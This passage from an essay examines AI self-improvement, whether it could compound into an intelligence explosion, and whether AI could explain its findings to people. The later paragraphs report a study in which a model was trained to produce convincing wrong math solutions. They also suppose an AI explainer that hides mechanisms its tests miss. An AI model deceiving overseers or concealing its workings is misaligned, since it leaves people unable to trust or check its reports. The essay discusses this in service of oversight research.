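Yudkowsky's 2002 paper contains a scale for judging such claims. In the first stage, an AI only speeds up finished code, as a compiler does. In the second, it improves a few of its own components without noticeably speeding up the work. In the third, it does a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all progress. In the fourth, the last he lists, it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well or more slowly. He acknowledged leaving out the stages where the AI matches and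 then surpasses them. The companies' accounts fit the third stage best, perhaps with some work in the fourth. Hall had wrongly expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace, and simple arithmetic suggests why. If AI does a fraction s of the work k times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

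1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.26, the factor is only about 1.35 even if the AI's part takes no time. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work. These figures are rough, because leading a project isn't the same as doing all of it, and Anthropic's 26% may not measure a share of anyone's time. Researchers with more help may also try projects they would otherwise have skipped.

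Even a large speed-up wouldn't be an intelligence explosion unless each improvement led to enough further ones. Turing compared minds to piles of uranium. In a small pile, each incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough one, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison with dominoes. If every improvement to an AI makes possible m others on average, one improvement eventually yields

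1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

in total, as long as m is less than 1. With m = 0.5 the total is 2, and with m = 0.9 it is 10. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Nobody knows the value of m for AI research. It probably changes over time, as easy improvements run out and better systems make new ones visible.

### Improving without self-knowledge

A seed AI was supposed to understand itself. The top level of another of Yudkowsky's scales is an AI that can connect the idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, to its source code and stored data. Today's models can't do this. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method it had not used.

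That ignorance hasn't stopped models from improving their successors, because AI builders, like human builders, need to know about the process, not the product. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. Gemini didn't need to know anything about its own weights to do this. Engineers could read the improved code, though both the model that wrote it and the model that benefited were opaque.

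Improvements of this kind may run out, as they did for Eurisko. An AI that had made the training code as efficient as possible might then gain more by editing a network directly, and to do that well it would have to know what the parts did. An AI with aims of its own would also want to know whether its successor shared them, which is the problem human developers face now. These are guesses about systems that don't exist, but they are the best reasons to think self-improving machines might eventually become experts in reverse engineering.

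### AI as the explainer

If they did, they might pass on what they learned. Hall ends his paper on this hope. He thinks human intelligence may be universal, meaning that it can keep learning without limit. If so, people could in theory understand anything a machine can, given enough time.

By his own figures, the difficulty is time. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it 1,000 times as fast, letting it do a lifetime of a person's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Nobody could keep up by reading everything. An explainer would have to summarize its findings, and the listener would need some way to tell whether the summary was right.

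The most encouraging experiment comes from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that seemed to correspond to strategic ideas, then dropped any that another program couldn't learn from examples and any that already appeared in human games. Four of the world's strongest grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried some new positions. All four did better the second time. With so few players, practice might explain some of the gain, but the study measured what the players had learned rather than how convincing an explanation sounded. AlphaZero gave no reasons in words, so the players had to infer them, as Browne and Nunn had done with the endgame tables.

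Explanations in words have done worse. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a sentence on what each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, responded to, and scored the sentence by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Explanations for a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. Later that year Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that had looked most reliable. They found high error rates, and altering the neurons hardly ever changed the model's behaviour as the explanations implied.

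An AI explainer may also learn to raise its score without making its explanations clearer. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became harder for people to check. They then rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify. People also found these easier to check, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy. They also trained a version to produce convincing wrong solutions, and people got worse at spotting its errors as training went on.

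Research is harder to check than school mathematics. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. They could judge the work because they had already spent months on the same questions, which nobody would have done for a truly new result.

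An explanation of a neural network is easier to test than most scientific claims because the network can be run. An investigator can ask the explainer to predict what the network will do on new inputs, or after a particular part is changed, and score the predictions automatically. The investigator can then test, as Schut did with the grandmasters, whether a person who has read the explanation makes better predictions than one who hasn't. Such tests catch many bad explanations. They can miss one that leaves out a mechanism that none of the test inputs trigger, like the code in Moore's combination lock, and an explainer trying to hide something would leave out that kind of mechanism.
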